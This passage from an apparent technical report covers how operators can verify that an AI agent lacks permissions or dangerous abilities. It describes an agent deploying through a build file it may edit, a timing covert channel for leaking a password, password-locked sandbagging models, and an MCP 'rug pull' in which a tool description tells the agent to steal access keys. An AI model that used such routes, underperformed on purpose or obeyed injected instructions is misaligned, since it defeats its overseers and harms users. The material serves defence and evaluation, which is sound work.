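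A command *leaks* a right if it adds the right to a cell that did not contain it. A configuration is *safe* for that right if no sequence of commands can leak it. Taken literally, this definition makes nearly every useful system unsafe, because owners share files. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest removing trusted subjects from the matrix and examining what the others can do. With Sam removed, we can prove that these rules don't let Joe give a third process the right to read Data, because Joe does not own the file and has no way to become its owner.

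No algorithm can produce such an answer for every set of rules. The proof relies on *Turing machines*, simple model computers that move along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time while changing their internal state. It has been known since the 1930s that no algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach a given final state. Harrison and colleagues show how to build a protection system that imitates any of these machines:

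1. Each subject stands for one cell of the tape and owns the subject that stands for the next cell.
2. The symbol in a cell is a right that the subject holds over itself. The machine's current state is another such right, held by the subject where the machine is now reading.
3. Each move of the machine becomes a command that checks for those rights, deletes them and enters the new ones. When the machine runs past the end of the tape, the command creates another subject.
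4. The final state is also a right, so it enters the matrix only if the machine reaches that state.

An algorithm that always decided whether a right could leak would therefore also decide whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do. The paper extends the result to a single, suitably chosen protection system, for which no algorithm can give the correct answer for every starting matrix.

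The question becomes decidable if the rules are restricted so that every command performs only one basic step, though Harrison and colleagues consider such systems unrealistic. It is also decidable if no command can create anything, but the computation probably grows exponentially with the size of the matrix. Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* later corrected two errors in Harrison and colleagues' paper, one of them in the analysis of single-step commands, but the main result still holds.

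The undecidability result for access rights shows that designers can easily write rules for which nobody can calculate how rights will spread. Readers often take it to mean that the calculation is never possible. Miller and Shapiro object to this reading in *Paradigm Regained* and cite three systems that researchers have shown to be decidable. An operator should therefore choose rules simple enough to analyse. Letting an agent create accounts, issue tokens and start sub-agents, each with power to do the same, makes the analysis much harder.

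### The take-grant model

Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, described one set of rules for which the question can be answered quickly. They were responding to repeated cases in which supposedly secure systems were broken into within hours. They argued that simple protection rules can interact in very complex ways, so informal arguments miss things that an attacker can use.

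The *take-grant model* represents a system as a graph. Each node is a subject or an object, and each arrow carries the rights that one node has over another. Four rules change the graph:

- **Take.** If A has the right "take" over B, A can acquire any right that B has.
- **Grant.** If A has the right "grant" over B, A can give B any right that A has.
- **Create.** A subject can add a new node and give itself any rights over it.
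- **Remove.** A subject can give up its rights over a node.

Suppose A can take rights from B, and A can read a file. Under these rules, B can also get the right to read the file if A cooperates, even though rights seem to flow only from B to A. B creates a new node, N, and holds both "take" and "grant" rights over it. A takes B's "grant" right over N and uses it to give N the right to read the file. B then takes that right from N.

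If every node can act, a subject can acquire a right over something exactly when some subject already has that right and a chain of "take" or "grant" arrows, pointing either way, connects the two subjects. A computer can check this by following the arrows once, so the time grows in proportion to the size of the graph, however many nodes the subjects might create later. Passive objects such as files make the conditions on the chain stricter, but the check still takes linear time. The journal article *A Linear Time Algorithm for Deciding Subject Security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) sets out the algorithm.

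### A build file that can deploy software

A graph is reliable only if its arrows are correct. For example, a coding agent might be allowed to edit a project's build file, a list of commands for turning source code into a finished program. A separate program, the build runner, executes those commands and also holds a key for *deploying*, or putting new software into live use. The agent's record contains the line "cannot deploy".

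```
agent           can edit    build file
build runner    executes    build file
build runner    can use     deployment key
deployment key  unlocks     live system
```

The agent's only permission concerns the build file. No arrow in this graph carries "take" or "grant", so the agent cannot acquire the right to use the key under the take-grant rules. An operator who stopped there would mark the claim as proved.

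But the agent can add a deployment command to the build file. The runner then executes the command with its own key and changes the live system. The agent has deployed software without holding the key, much as the user in Hardy's story overwrote a billing file through the compiler.

The analysis showed only that a permission could not pass to the agent, but the record was about what the agent could bring about. The agent lacks permission to deploy but has authority to do so. Miller and Shapiro illustrate this distinction with a password file that Alice has permission to read and Bob does not. If Alice is willing to send Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read it, even though the table of permissions has not changed.

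To catch the build-file route, the operator has to add a "take" arrow from the agent to the build runner, because anyone who can write the commands a program executes can use that program's rights. The "take" rule then lets the agent use the key, so "cannot deploy" is false. The same reasoning applies to anything that acts on text an agent can change, including scheduled jobs, spreadsheet macros and other agents that read its messages.

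The operators could repair this by moving the key to a second runner that executes only build files a person has reviewed. The agent would still control the first runner but could no longer deploy from it. The claim would then depend on the reviewer, who might approve a harmful line by mistake, so the accurate claim is that the agent "cannot deploy without a reviewer's approval".

Miller and Shapiro explain this in terms of bounds. An analysis based only on the arrangement of permissions must assume that every program might misuse any permission it holds. It can give a reliable "no" or a "maybe", and the "maybe" often covers things that would never happen. Taking the behaviour of some programs or people into account gives a tighter bound, but the result is only as reliable as the analyst's knowledge of them. An AI agent's behaviour is hard to predict, so it is safer to assume that it might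 misuse its permissions. Relying on known behaviour is more reasonable for a short, fixed program, such as a script that compares a file with its reviewed copy.

### Automated policy checks in cloud services

Cloud customers can already automate part of this analysis. *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (AWS, 2023) announced checks that Amazon's customers can run on an access policy before putting it into effect. The software treats the policy as a logical formula and looks for any request it would allow, including combinations that testers might not think to try.

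The AWS user guide now lists three checks. One compares a revised policy with the old version and fails if the new one allows more. Another fails if the policy grants access the customer has named as forbidden. The third, added in June 2024, looks for public access (AWS, 2024).

The check for forbidden access is close to a negative declaration that a machine can verify. AWS's *CheckAccessNotGranted* (2025) describes the inputs, which are a list of actions and resources and the text of one policy, all supplied by the customer. If the invoice folder were in Amazon's cloud storage, the operators could list writing and deleting as forbidden actions for that folder and run the check whenever somebody edited the assistant's policy. A policy that allowed "all storage actions" would fail, even without the word "delete" in it.

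Removing a condition from a policy can also grant new access. In an example on the AWS security blog, a new policy allows the same actions as the old one but leaves out a condition that had limited them. The comparison of the two policies fails because the new one may allow more than intended. A reviewer skimming the list of actions could easily miss this.

A pass does not prove that the agent cannot delete invoices. The check covers only one policy, and in Amazon's cloud a second policy attached to the storage folder can grant access that the agent's own policy doesn't mention. The agent may also have permission to change the code of a cloud function that runs with wider rights, which is the same problem as with the build file. The operators can add that permission to the forbidden list, but only if they think of it. The check also can't detect passwords left in files that would let the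 agent use another account, because a policy describes only what its own account may do. The policy in force may also differ from the file that passed if an administrator edits it by hand.

An operator can cover part of this gap by running the check on every policy that applies to the agent or to any program it controls. The graph lists those programs, which is a good reason to draw it first.

### Building the environment without a route

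Operators can remove access routes instead of searching for them. AgentBound's containers do this for MCP servers, and operating systems offer similar controls for individual programs.

OpenBSD, a free, security-focused operating system, has two system calls that a program can use to limit its own access. With `pledge`, a running program gives the kernel, the core of the operating system, a list of the kinds of operation it will still need, such as reading files or using the network. If the program later attempts anything else, the kernel kills it by default and logs the violation. The program can shorten the list but never lengthen it. With `unveil`, the program names the files and folders it needs, and the kernel hides the rest of the file system from it. A final `unveil` call prevents further changes to that list.

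The process that reads invoices could start up, unveil the invoice folder for reading, and pledge to use only basic operations, file reading and the network. An attacker who then took over the process through a malformed invoice could not start a shell or write a file. The operating system enforces these limits, so they serve as a record of what the process cannot do, and the log entry for a violation alerts the record-keeper.

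The network pledge doesn't distinguish between hosts, so enforcing "cannot contact other hosts" would still require a firewall. A program that keeps the right to start other programs can launch one that has no pledge, unless it has also set restrictions for the programs it starts. Neither call controls what other processes do on the program's behalf.

The way a tool receives its inputs also determines how much access it needs. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that copy a file. With `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, `cp` receives two file names and opens the files itself, so it must be able to open any file the user might name. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's shell opens both files and passes them to `cat`. `cat` could do this job with access to those two files alone, although on today's systems it still runs with all of the user's rights. Tools for agents usually work like `cp`.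 If the agent software opened each invoice and passed its contents to the program that extracts the figures, that program would need no access to the folder.

### What the seL4 proofs rule out

All of these controls depend on a kernel that works correctly, because a flaw in it could let a program escape its container or bypass its pledge. seL4, a very small kernel for systems that need high assurance, comes with mathematical proofs that a computer has checked step by step.

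Two of the proofs concern changes to data and to access rights. *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, by Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, starts from a policy graph like those above, in which labels represent the parts of a system and arrows represent the rights between them. The *integrity* theorem sets an upper bound on what a part can modify. The *authority confinement* theorem sets one on how rights can spread, so no sequence of requests to the kernel can give an untrusted part more rights than the policy allows. In this report's terms, the policy graph provides a *U* for these kinds of access.

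The running example is a device that connects a terminal to one of two networks with different security classifications. A copy of Linux routes the traffic, and it is far too large for anyone to verify. The proof doesn't require examining that code, because the bound follows from the policy and the kernel alone. This makes the approach attractive for AI agents, whose behaviour nobody can derive from their code either.

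One condition of the theorem is that no untrusted part has complete control over another part, since it could make that part act for it. The device's small manager program can reach both networks and has enough authority to break the confinement, so the theorem doesn't cover its actions and the designers have to verify it separately. The theorem wouldn't cover the build runner's actions either, so the runner would also need separate verification.

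seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what else the result depends on. It includes about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on ARM processors, about 1,200 lines that run at start-up, and the hardware. Devices that write directly to memory must be absent or behave properly. The experience of the developers suggests that this list is in the right place. According to seL4, nobody has found a functional defect in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since the first proof in 2009, but people have found small defects in every class of unverified code. Somebody also has to set the system up as the policy describes, because a correct kernel will faithfully enforce a careless configuration.

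### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Proofs of this kind used to take years of expert work, but AI models have sharply reduced the effort. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude, in collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

The starting point was a collection of existing *fuzz tests*, which feed a piece of software huge numbers of random inputs to see whether any of them make it crash. However long such a test runs, it covers only the inputs it has tried. Anthropic expressed the expected outcomes of these tests as properties that the compiled programs should have for every input within set limits. Claude then wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq checked them against those properties. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash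 Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) says that the work took a few weeks and gives the bounds of the result:

- The proofs cover 239 entry points, or about two per library.
- Inputs must be smaller than 64 MB.
- The program runs as a single thread on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical model of Linux.
- Under those conditions the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

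Each proof therefore shows that something is absent, but only within stated limits. For the invoice assistant, a memory error in a library that reads invoice files could let a specially made invoice run an attacker's code. The claim "cannot run commands" would then be false even though the container had no shell. A proof that the library has no such errors would rule out this attack through the entry points the proof covers.

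The operators would have to check that the bounds fit their own system. Claude fixed bugs in some libraries before proving them safe, so an unpatched copy may still contain the fault. Most servers use x86 processors, and a proof about RISC-V machine code doesn't carry over to the code a compiler produces for x86. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) begins to address this gap with a proof covering an entire Linux program compiled for x86, and describes that processor family as notably harder to model.

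The property also has little to do with permission. A library that quietly sent every invoice to a stranger and then exited normally would satisfy it. Ruling that out would require proving a different property, such as "this program never opens a network connection".

Choosing and checking such statements is now a larger share of the work. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes deciding what to prove and under which assumptions. Their company sells verification services, but figures from Google DeepMind also support this view. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging app, using AI agents that generated about 6.5 million lines of proof, all of which a machine can check. The result also depends on about 26,000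 lines that define the security properties and the processor's behaviour, and an error there could produce a valid proof of the wrong thing.

### Covert channels

Even a perfect proof about permissions leaves out some ways of passing information. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson described a customer who lets someone else's program process confidential data and wants to be sure that the program cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Even if the program cannot write the data to a file or send it in a message, it could encode the data in its bill, lock and unlock a file while another program watches, or alternate between heavy and light use of the processor, which slows other programs in a pattern they can measure. Lampson called the last kind of route a *covert channel* because nobody designed it to carry information.

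The invoice assistant has such a channel through the one host it may contact. If it sent each request either immediately or a second late, an observer who could time the requests would receive one bit from each. A password of 16 characters, at 8 bits per character, would need 128 requests, which a busy office might generate in a morning. The firewall would allow them all, and the log would show only declared actions. The risk is small for most companies, because the observer would need access to the accounting service's records or to the network between the assistant and that service. Still, the claim that the assistant "cannot reveal a password to an outsider" would be too strong.

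Formal work tends to exclude these channels or cover only some of them. Miller and Shapiro restrict their analysis to effects that pass through the system's official rules. The seL4 proof of confidentiality covers information that one program could leave for another in the kernel's storage, but not information conveyed by the timing of events, and the seL4 project says that all such proofs "can never be absolute". Researchers have built and tested defences against timing channels for seL4, and Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes work towards a proof that these defences are correct.

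Limiting a covert channel is often more realistic than claiming that none exists. If software outside the assistant's control released its requests at fixed intervals, their timing would carry much less information, though this would add some delay. The operators could then estimate how many bits per day might still leak and decide whether that matters.

### What "verified absent" can mean

The phrase "verified absent" has no fixed meaning, just as Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, observes that people mean many different things by "formally verified". One operator may use it for a single failed connection and another for a machine-checked theorem. A record should therefore state the method, the configuration and the exclusions. For the assistant's most important limit, the entry might read as follows, assuming that the operators have run the tests and analysed the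 rules:

```yaml
contact_other_hosts:
  attempted: "2026-12-01, from the agent's process, by name and by number: blocked; control succeeded"
  analysed: "firewall rules allow accounting.example, port 443, and nothing else"
  assumes: "firewall and container work correctly; accounting service forwards nothing"
  not_covered: "contents and timing of permitted requests"
```

The third line is the most likely to fail unnoticed. If the accounting service adds a feature that forwards documents to other companies, the assistant may be able to reach those companies through it, even though the firewall still blocks every direct connection and the original test still passes.

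## Testing whether a model lacks an ability

Every absence in the invoice assistant's manifest depends on something outside the model, such as a firewall rule or an account's rights. Suppose the operators also want to record that the model cannot find and exploit a flaw in the accounting service's software. No setting controls this ability, which depends on the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Nobody can read a list of abilities from the weights, so the operators have to give the model the task and see whether it fails.

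Occasionally a model's design is enough to show that it lacks an ability. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives the example of GPT-2, an early text model, whose architecture and training data show that it cannot process audio. Few abilities that an operator would worry about can be ruled out this easily.

A model may also succeed only occasionally, perhaps once in 500 attempts. "Cannot" is too imprecise here, so the operators need to specify a success rate, for example that the model succeeds in fewer than 1% of attempts under stated conditions.

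### How many failures are enough

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) treats testing whether a model lacks an ability as a one-sided statistical test. The tester picks a threshold success rate *p*₀, runs *n* independent trials, and uses the number of successes to judge whether the true rate must be below *p*₀.

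The simplest case is a test with no successes. If the true rate were exactly *p*₀, each trial would fail with probability 1 − *p*₀, and all *n* would fail with probability (1 − *p*₀)ⁿ. At any higher rate, an unbroken run of failures would be even less likely. The tester can therefore reject a rate of *p*₀ or more when

(1 − *p*₀)ⁿ ≤ α,

where α is the accepted risk of wrongly clearing a model whose rate is *p*₀. With α at the usual 5%, a threshold of 1% needs 299 trials and a threshold of 0.1% needs 2,995. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reaches the same numbers for tests of harmful output. As a rule of thumb, the number of trials is three divided by the threshold.

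The same formula gives the highest success rate a finished test has not excluded, which is 1 − α^(1/*n*) after *n* failures and no successes.

| Trials, all failed | Highest rate not excluded (α = 5%) | Chance that a model with a true rate of 0.1% gets this result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 99% |
| 41 | 7% | 96% |
| 299 | 1% | 74% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 59% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 5% |

The middle column never reaches zero. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) states the rule formally and adds that an observed rate of zero is an estimate and doesn't prove that the true rate is zero.

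Testing several abilities at once raises the risk of a false clearance. If a model's true rate is 1% on each of ten abilities, ten separate tests at the 5% level have about a 40% chance of wrongly clearing at least one. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each ability needs 528 trials instead of 299, for a total of 5,280. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a Simes correction, which considers the results together and is generally less strict.

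Testers who want to stop early need a test designed for that. Someone who restarts the count of failures after each success will eventually conclude that almost any weak model lacks the ability. A model that succeeds 1% of the time produces 299 failures in a row after about 1,900 trials on average.

For early stopping, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the *sequential probability ratio test*, which compares *p*₀ with some lower rate *p*₁ after every trial. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives the running score after *n* trials with *S* successes:

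*L* = *S* log(*p*₁/*p*₀) + (*n* − *S*) log((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)).

If *p*₀ is 1% and *p*₁ is 0.1%, each failure adds about 0.009 to the score and each success subtracts about 2.3. The tester stops when the score reaches an upper or lower limit, accepting the low rate at the upper limit and dropping the claim at the lower one.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that sequential testing takes up to 40% fewer trials on average when the ability is absent. That saving can't apply to the 299-trial test, because 298 straight failures are not quite enough at the 5% level, however the tester schedules them. It must apply to larger tests that allow an occasional success. For example, a fixed test that allows one success needs 473 trials, while a sequential test with roughly the same error rates can stop after 322 straight failures, about a third fewer.

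They also applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative results were underpowered, meaning the evaluators had run too few trials for the thresholds their policy claims implied. This can easily happen with public test suites. Of the eight that Kaur reviewed, seven have at least 299 prompts, but the largest has 2,100, so none could exclude a rate of 0.1%.

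### Why a model can pass and still succeed later

A model with a true success rate of 0.1% passes the 299-trial test about 74% of the time. Passing is the correct result, since 0.1% is below 1%. But the same model would succeed about ten times in 10,000 attempts, and an attacker running an automated agent could make that many. If a single success is enough to break into the accounting service, it would be dangerous to record that the model "cannot exploit the accounting service".

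The threshold should therefore depend on how many attempts someone could make. To keep the expected number of successes in 10,000 attempts at one or fewer, *p*₀ has to be 0.01%, which takes about 30,000 trials without a success. In general, the tester needs roughly three times as many trials as the number of attempts the claim is meant to cover.

Repeated testing cannot practically rule out very rare successes. Kaur calculates that a model that succeeds on average once in 100,000 trials would still fail all 100,000 trials 37% of the time. She argues that in such cases evaluators should rely on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks.

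### When the tasks resemble each other

The formula assumes independent trials. Tests often include families of tasks written from one template, and a model that fails one task in a family will probably fail the others for the same reason. As a first approximation, Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of tasks in a family and ρ is the correlation between them. With 25 tasks per family and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 299-trial test needs about 1,017 trials.

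An expert who adjusts each prompt to the model's last answer produces even fewer independent trials. Kaur counts such a session as one trial, however many prompts it contains.

A test also covers only the kind of task it includes. In July 2026, UK and US government institutes assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). On 41 tasks involving flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, the model never managed to run code of its choice, according to TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack*. The strongest comparison models averaged 20 successes. By the formula, 0 successes in 41 tasks rules out only success rates above about 7%, and even that is optimistic because all the tasks concern one piece of software.

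Moonshot's own exploit test also requires running chosen code, but on programs such as the Linux kernel. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks in that test. The tests differ in other ways, so the two results don't conflict. But recording the V8 result as "cannot write working exploits" would have been wrong for a third of Moonshot's tasks.

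### Weak prompts, missing tools and small budgets

Running more trials cannot correct for a test that never gave the model a fair chance. *Elicitation* means getting a model's best performance through better prompts, suitable tools, more time or further training. In a framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a developer promises to use these methods on a scale that matches the resources a misuser could have. This is the right standard for claiming that a model lacks an ability, but the assessment criticises the framework for not specifying those resources.

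Added instructions and skills can affect results more than the choice of model does. *ClawsBench* (2026) tested agents on office work in simulated workspaces. Without these additions, between 39% and 65% of runs ended within three steps, which the researchers attribute to missing information about the environment rather than lack of ability. With the full set of instructions, the five best models all scored between 53% and 63%. An evaluator who had tested the agents only without the additions would have recorded many inabilities that a page or two of text removes.

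Evaluators also limit how many *tokens* (the word fragments a model reads and writes) an agent may use on a task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) raised these limits on several benchmarks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that agents solved about 8% of the institute's narrow cyber tasks only with 10 million tokens or more. One simulated network attack, "The Last Ones", would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

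AISI also estimated the length, in human working time, of the longest cyber task that the best models complete 80% of the time. The estimate rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts off the hardest tasks first.

On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget, perhaps because an agent can't test medical advice the way it can test code by running it. A plateau like this is decent evidence that a bigger budget wouldn't change the result. But in cybersecurity, AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau at the budgets tested, so a failure there is evidence only that the model can't do the task within the budget used.

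Running 299 trials at 30 million tokens each would take about 9 billion tokens, so evaluators run long tasks only a few times. AISI reported results on "The Last Ones" from ten attempts per model. If all ten of a model's attempts had failed, that would have ruled out only success rates above 26%.

These tests also need a positive control, and Kaur recommends a reference model known to have the ability. A procedure that separates models with the ability from models without it can also save many trials. In Kaur's illustration, a search succeeds against 90% of models with the problem and 10% of those without it. A single failure of that search provides as much evidence as about 4,400 fixed prompts do for a behaviour with a rate of 0.1%.

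### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Running more trials doesn't rule this out, because a model that deliberately fails 299 times can do the same 2,995 times.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, staged a contest to see whether evaluators could detect sandbagging. One team trained five models based on Llama 3.3 70B. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were harmless but had distracting quirks, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to tell the two groups apart without knowing the password.

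At first, the second team could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing a sandbagger and accusing all three harmless models of sandbagging. When it could also train the models, it classified two correctly.

The training results are much more encouraging for a record of absence than this score suggests. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It also improved some harmless models, which is why it worked poorly as a detector. But an operator who wants to record an inability doesn't need to know why the model failed. If the model succeeds after training on one demonstration, it was at least close to having the ability and shouldn't be recorded as lacking it.

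The demonstration has to match the task. Neither training on other tasks nor training the models not to refuse reliably restored performance. For a dangerous task, somebody would therefore have to write a correct solution or get one from a stronger model. Taylor and colleagues also warn that performance may be easier to restore in models trained to respond to a password than in models that deliberately underperform without being trained to.

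### Removing the training data

Developers sometimes offer a different kind of evidence, which is that they removed the relevant material before training. A model trained without any text about a subject should do poorly on questions about it. Evidence does support this expectation, but less strongly than it first appears to.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data from which they had filtered text related to biological threats. They tested the models with harmless questions on related biology. The filtered models did badly on these questions but lost no unrelated abilities. The models also resisted *fine-tuning* (further training on a chosen set of examples) for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as long as safeguards added after training lasted.

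However, a filtered model could still use the missing knowledge when somebody put it in the prompt, as a search tool would. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with retrieved text. A record that an agent does not know something can therefore become false when the agent gains web access.

A more recent experiment found much less protection from filtering. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed medical documents from the training data of smaller models and counted how many tokens of medical text it took to undo the effect. They stopped when a model predicted medical papers as well as one trained on everything. For their models with about 1 billion parameters:

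| Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | 0.10 million |
| Filtering, then unlearning after training | 0.15 million |
| Filtering, with active suppression during training | 2.09 million |

The first figure is about the length of a novel. In the third method, Glarou and Jaggi regularly interrupted ordinary training with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. The effect was about 20 times harder to undo than that of filtering alone, and the advantage grew with model size. Still, 2 million tokens is a small amount of training data, and anyone with the model's weights could fine-tune it on that much.

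The gap between 0.10 million and 300 million tokens is probably due in large part to what each team measured. A model can get better at predicting medical papers partly by learning their style and vocabulary, but answering questions about pathogens requires specific facts. Medicine is also a broad subject that overlaps with much of what remained in the training data. Neither number can safely be applied to another ability.

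Moonshot tried removal on a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. The model has about 3 trillion parameters and open weights, so anyone can download and modify it. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws had risen steadily during the later stages of training. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general data and to security exercises in *reinforcement learning*, the stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. It removed both. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the model kept its general coding skills.

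Moonshot then compared the result with a version trained without the removal. In each task, the agent received a program's source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to run code of its choice.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, data not removed | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |

Removing the hacking data doubled the share of unsolved tasks, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. This is probably because much of the skill comes from general programming, which Moonshot deliberately kept. An operator who read only that Moonshot had removed the hacking data might have recorded that the model lacked the ability, even though it was more than twice as successful as its predecessor. Operators can expect data removal to lower a model's score, but they need a test to find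 out by how much.

### How developers word the claim

Developers of the most capable models have become reluctant to claim that a dangerous ability is absent. O'Brien and colleagues collect several examples from 2025. Anthropic activated stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model could significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as having high biological and chemical capability as a precaution. Google DeepMind said that revisions of Gemini 2.5 Pro might reach the company's critical level within a few months. Anthropic and OpenAI acted as if the ability were present because they could not show that it was absent, and this is a sensible default for a record too.

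Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that the model remained behind the best closed models. That comparison may be a reasonable basis for releasing the model, but it doesn't show that the model lacks any ability, and it will change whenever a competitor releases something new.

Even cautious wording can lack support. The forum post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticizes OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, because OpenAI explained neither how it reached this conclusion nor which results would have changed its mind. On most of these biology tests, the model o3 matched or beat human experts. OpenAI could have answered much of this criticism by writing down a threshold before testing.

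AISI considers a claim of inability adequate when a system's abilities are low enough, but holds that confidence in the claim should fall as test results approach the level at which the system would be considered unsafe. *Safety Cases* (2024) asks developers to show a large margin, since later improvements in agent software could make a model more capable than it was when tested.

The invoice assistant's operators are unlikely to be able to do all this. They would need a test copy of the accounting service, hundreds of long trials, a reference model that can exploit such flaws, and the right to fine-tune the model they use. Without these, they should write "not ruled out" in the entry and rely instead on the assistant's lack of a shell and its narrow network access. An operator who does run the tests should record in the entry the threshold, the number and type of trials, the token budget,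 the tools, and the prompts.

### Changes that reopen the claim

Any of these changes should return a tested inability to "not ruled out" until somebody repeats the test:

- **New weights**, including a fine-tuned copy or an update under the same name. After no model had completed AISI's second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, as AISI reports.
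- **New tools or reference material**, such as web search.
- **New agent software or instructions**, which made more difference in *ClawsBench* than the choice among the leading models.
- **A larger budget.** This can happen without any technical change, because a fall in the price of tokens lets the same user buy longer attempts.

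## Finding new access when tools, permissions or software change

When the invoice assistant's operators switch to a new model, they have to repeat the ability tests. The rest of the system changes more often, because developers revise server tools and update libraries, and administrators edit permissions. The operators can find much of the access these changes add by comparing the new version of the system with the version on record before it handles a real invoice.

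1. **Fix the baseline.** Save the full text of every tool definition, the exact version of every library, the access policies, and the rights attached to each credential. The best time is when the manifest's tests have just passed, because a baseline saved later may already include the access it is supposed to reveal.
2. **Compute the difference.** List what the new version can do that the old one could not. Deletions matter too, since deleting a restriction grants access.
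3. **Classify each addition.** Translate it into the vocabulary *V*. An addition that falls within *D*, the declared actions, needs only a new baseline. An addition in *N* contradicts a recorded absence. If no entry fits, the vocabulary is too narrow, and the operators should treat the action as absent until somebody adds an entry for it.
4. **Block or approve.** Hold back any update that adds something in *N* until the record's owner decides. If the owner approves it, the operators change the manifest, repeat the tests for the remaining absences and save a new baseline.

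This works well for software that the operators install themselves. It is harder for tools on somebody else's server, because the provider can change them at any time and the operators have no update to hold back. For these tools, the comparison has to run each time the agent fetches the tool list.

### How MCP servers announce changes

An MCP client can subscribe to notifications of changes to a server's tools. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, a client using the July 2026 revision opens a stream with a `subscriptions/listen` request and opts in to `toolsListChanged`. When a notification arrives, the client sends `tools/list` again to get the new definitions.

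The notification doesn't include what changed. Model Context Protocol's *Notifications*, a guide to one of the official development kits, describes a server that registers a reporting tool, changes its description to "Run the weekly report and email it", and then disables the tool. The kit sends an identical message each time, so a client that doesn't fetch the tool list can't tell whether the tool now sends email or is no longer available.

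These announcements are also unreliable, because sending them is optional in practice. GitLab's *Implement MCP List Changed Notification handler endpoint* quotes the specification, under which a server that supports the notifications "should" send them, and a malicious server can choose not to. Some clients have also ignored them. *MCP*, a user's request on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, reports that Cursor's command-line version did not fetch the new list until the user restarted the session. An operator can treat a notification as a reason to check early, but shouldn't treat the lack of one as evidence that nothing changed.

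### Tools that change after approval

In a *rug pull*, a provider maliciously alters a tool after the user has approved it. Bühler and colleagues give the example of a weather tool that works normally at first. After the third call, the server changes the tool's description to instruct the agent to read a system configuration file and retrieve the access keys in it. A careful review before the first call would have found nothing wrong.

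According to *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for signed tool definitions, MCP clients typically don't fetch and check a tool's full definition again after the user approves it. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, adds that clients don't alert users when a definition changes. So an operator who wants this check will probably have to add it.

The operator usually stores a hash of each tool's definition, computed from its name, description, parameters and safety hints in a fixed layout. The agent software recomputes the hashes whenever it receives the tool list and refuses any tool whose hash has changed. The fixed layout prevents false alarms when a server sends the same fields in a different order. The software should hash the definitions in the list it is about to give the model, because a separate program that fetches its own copy may receive a different list.

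In the weather example, the hash would change as soon as the agent received the new description. It would also change if a parameter were added or a "read-only" hint were removed. But the hash changes whether someone corrects a spelling mistake or adds an instruction to steal keys, so the operator also needs the old text to see what changed.

### How often definitions change

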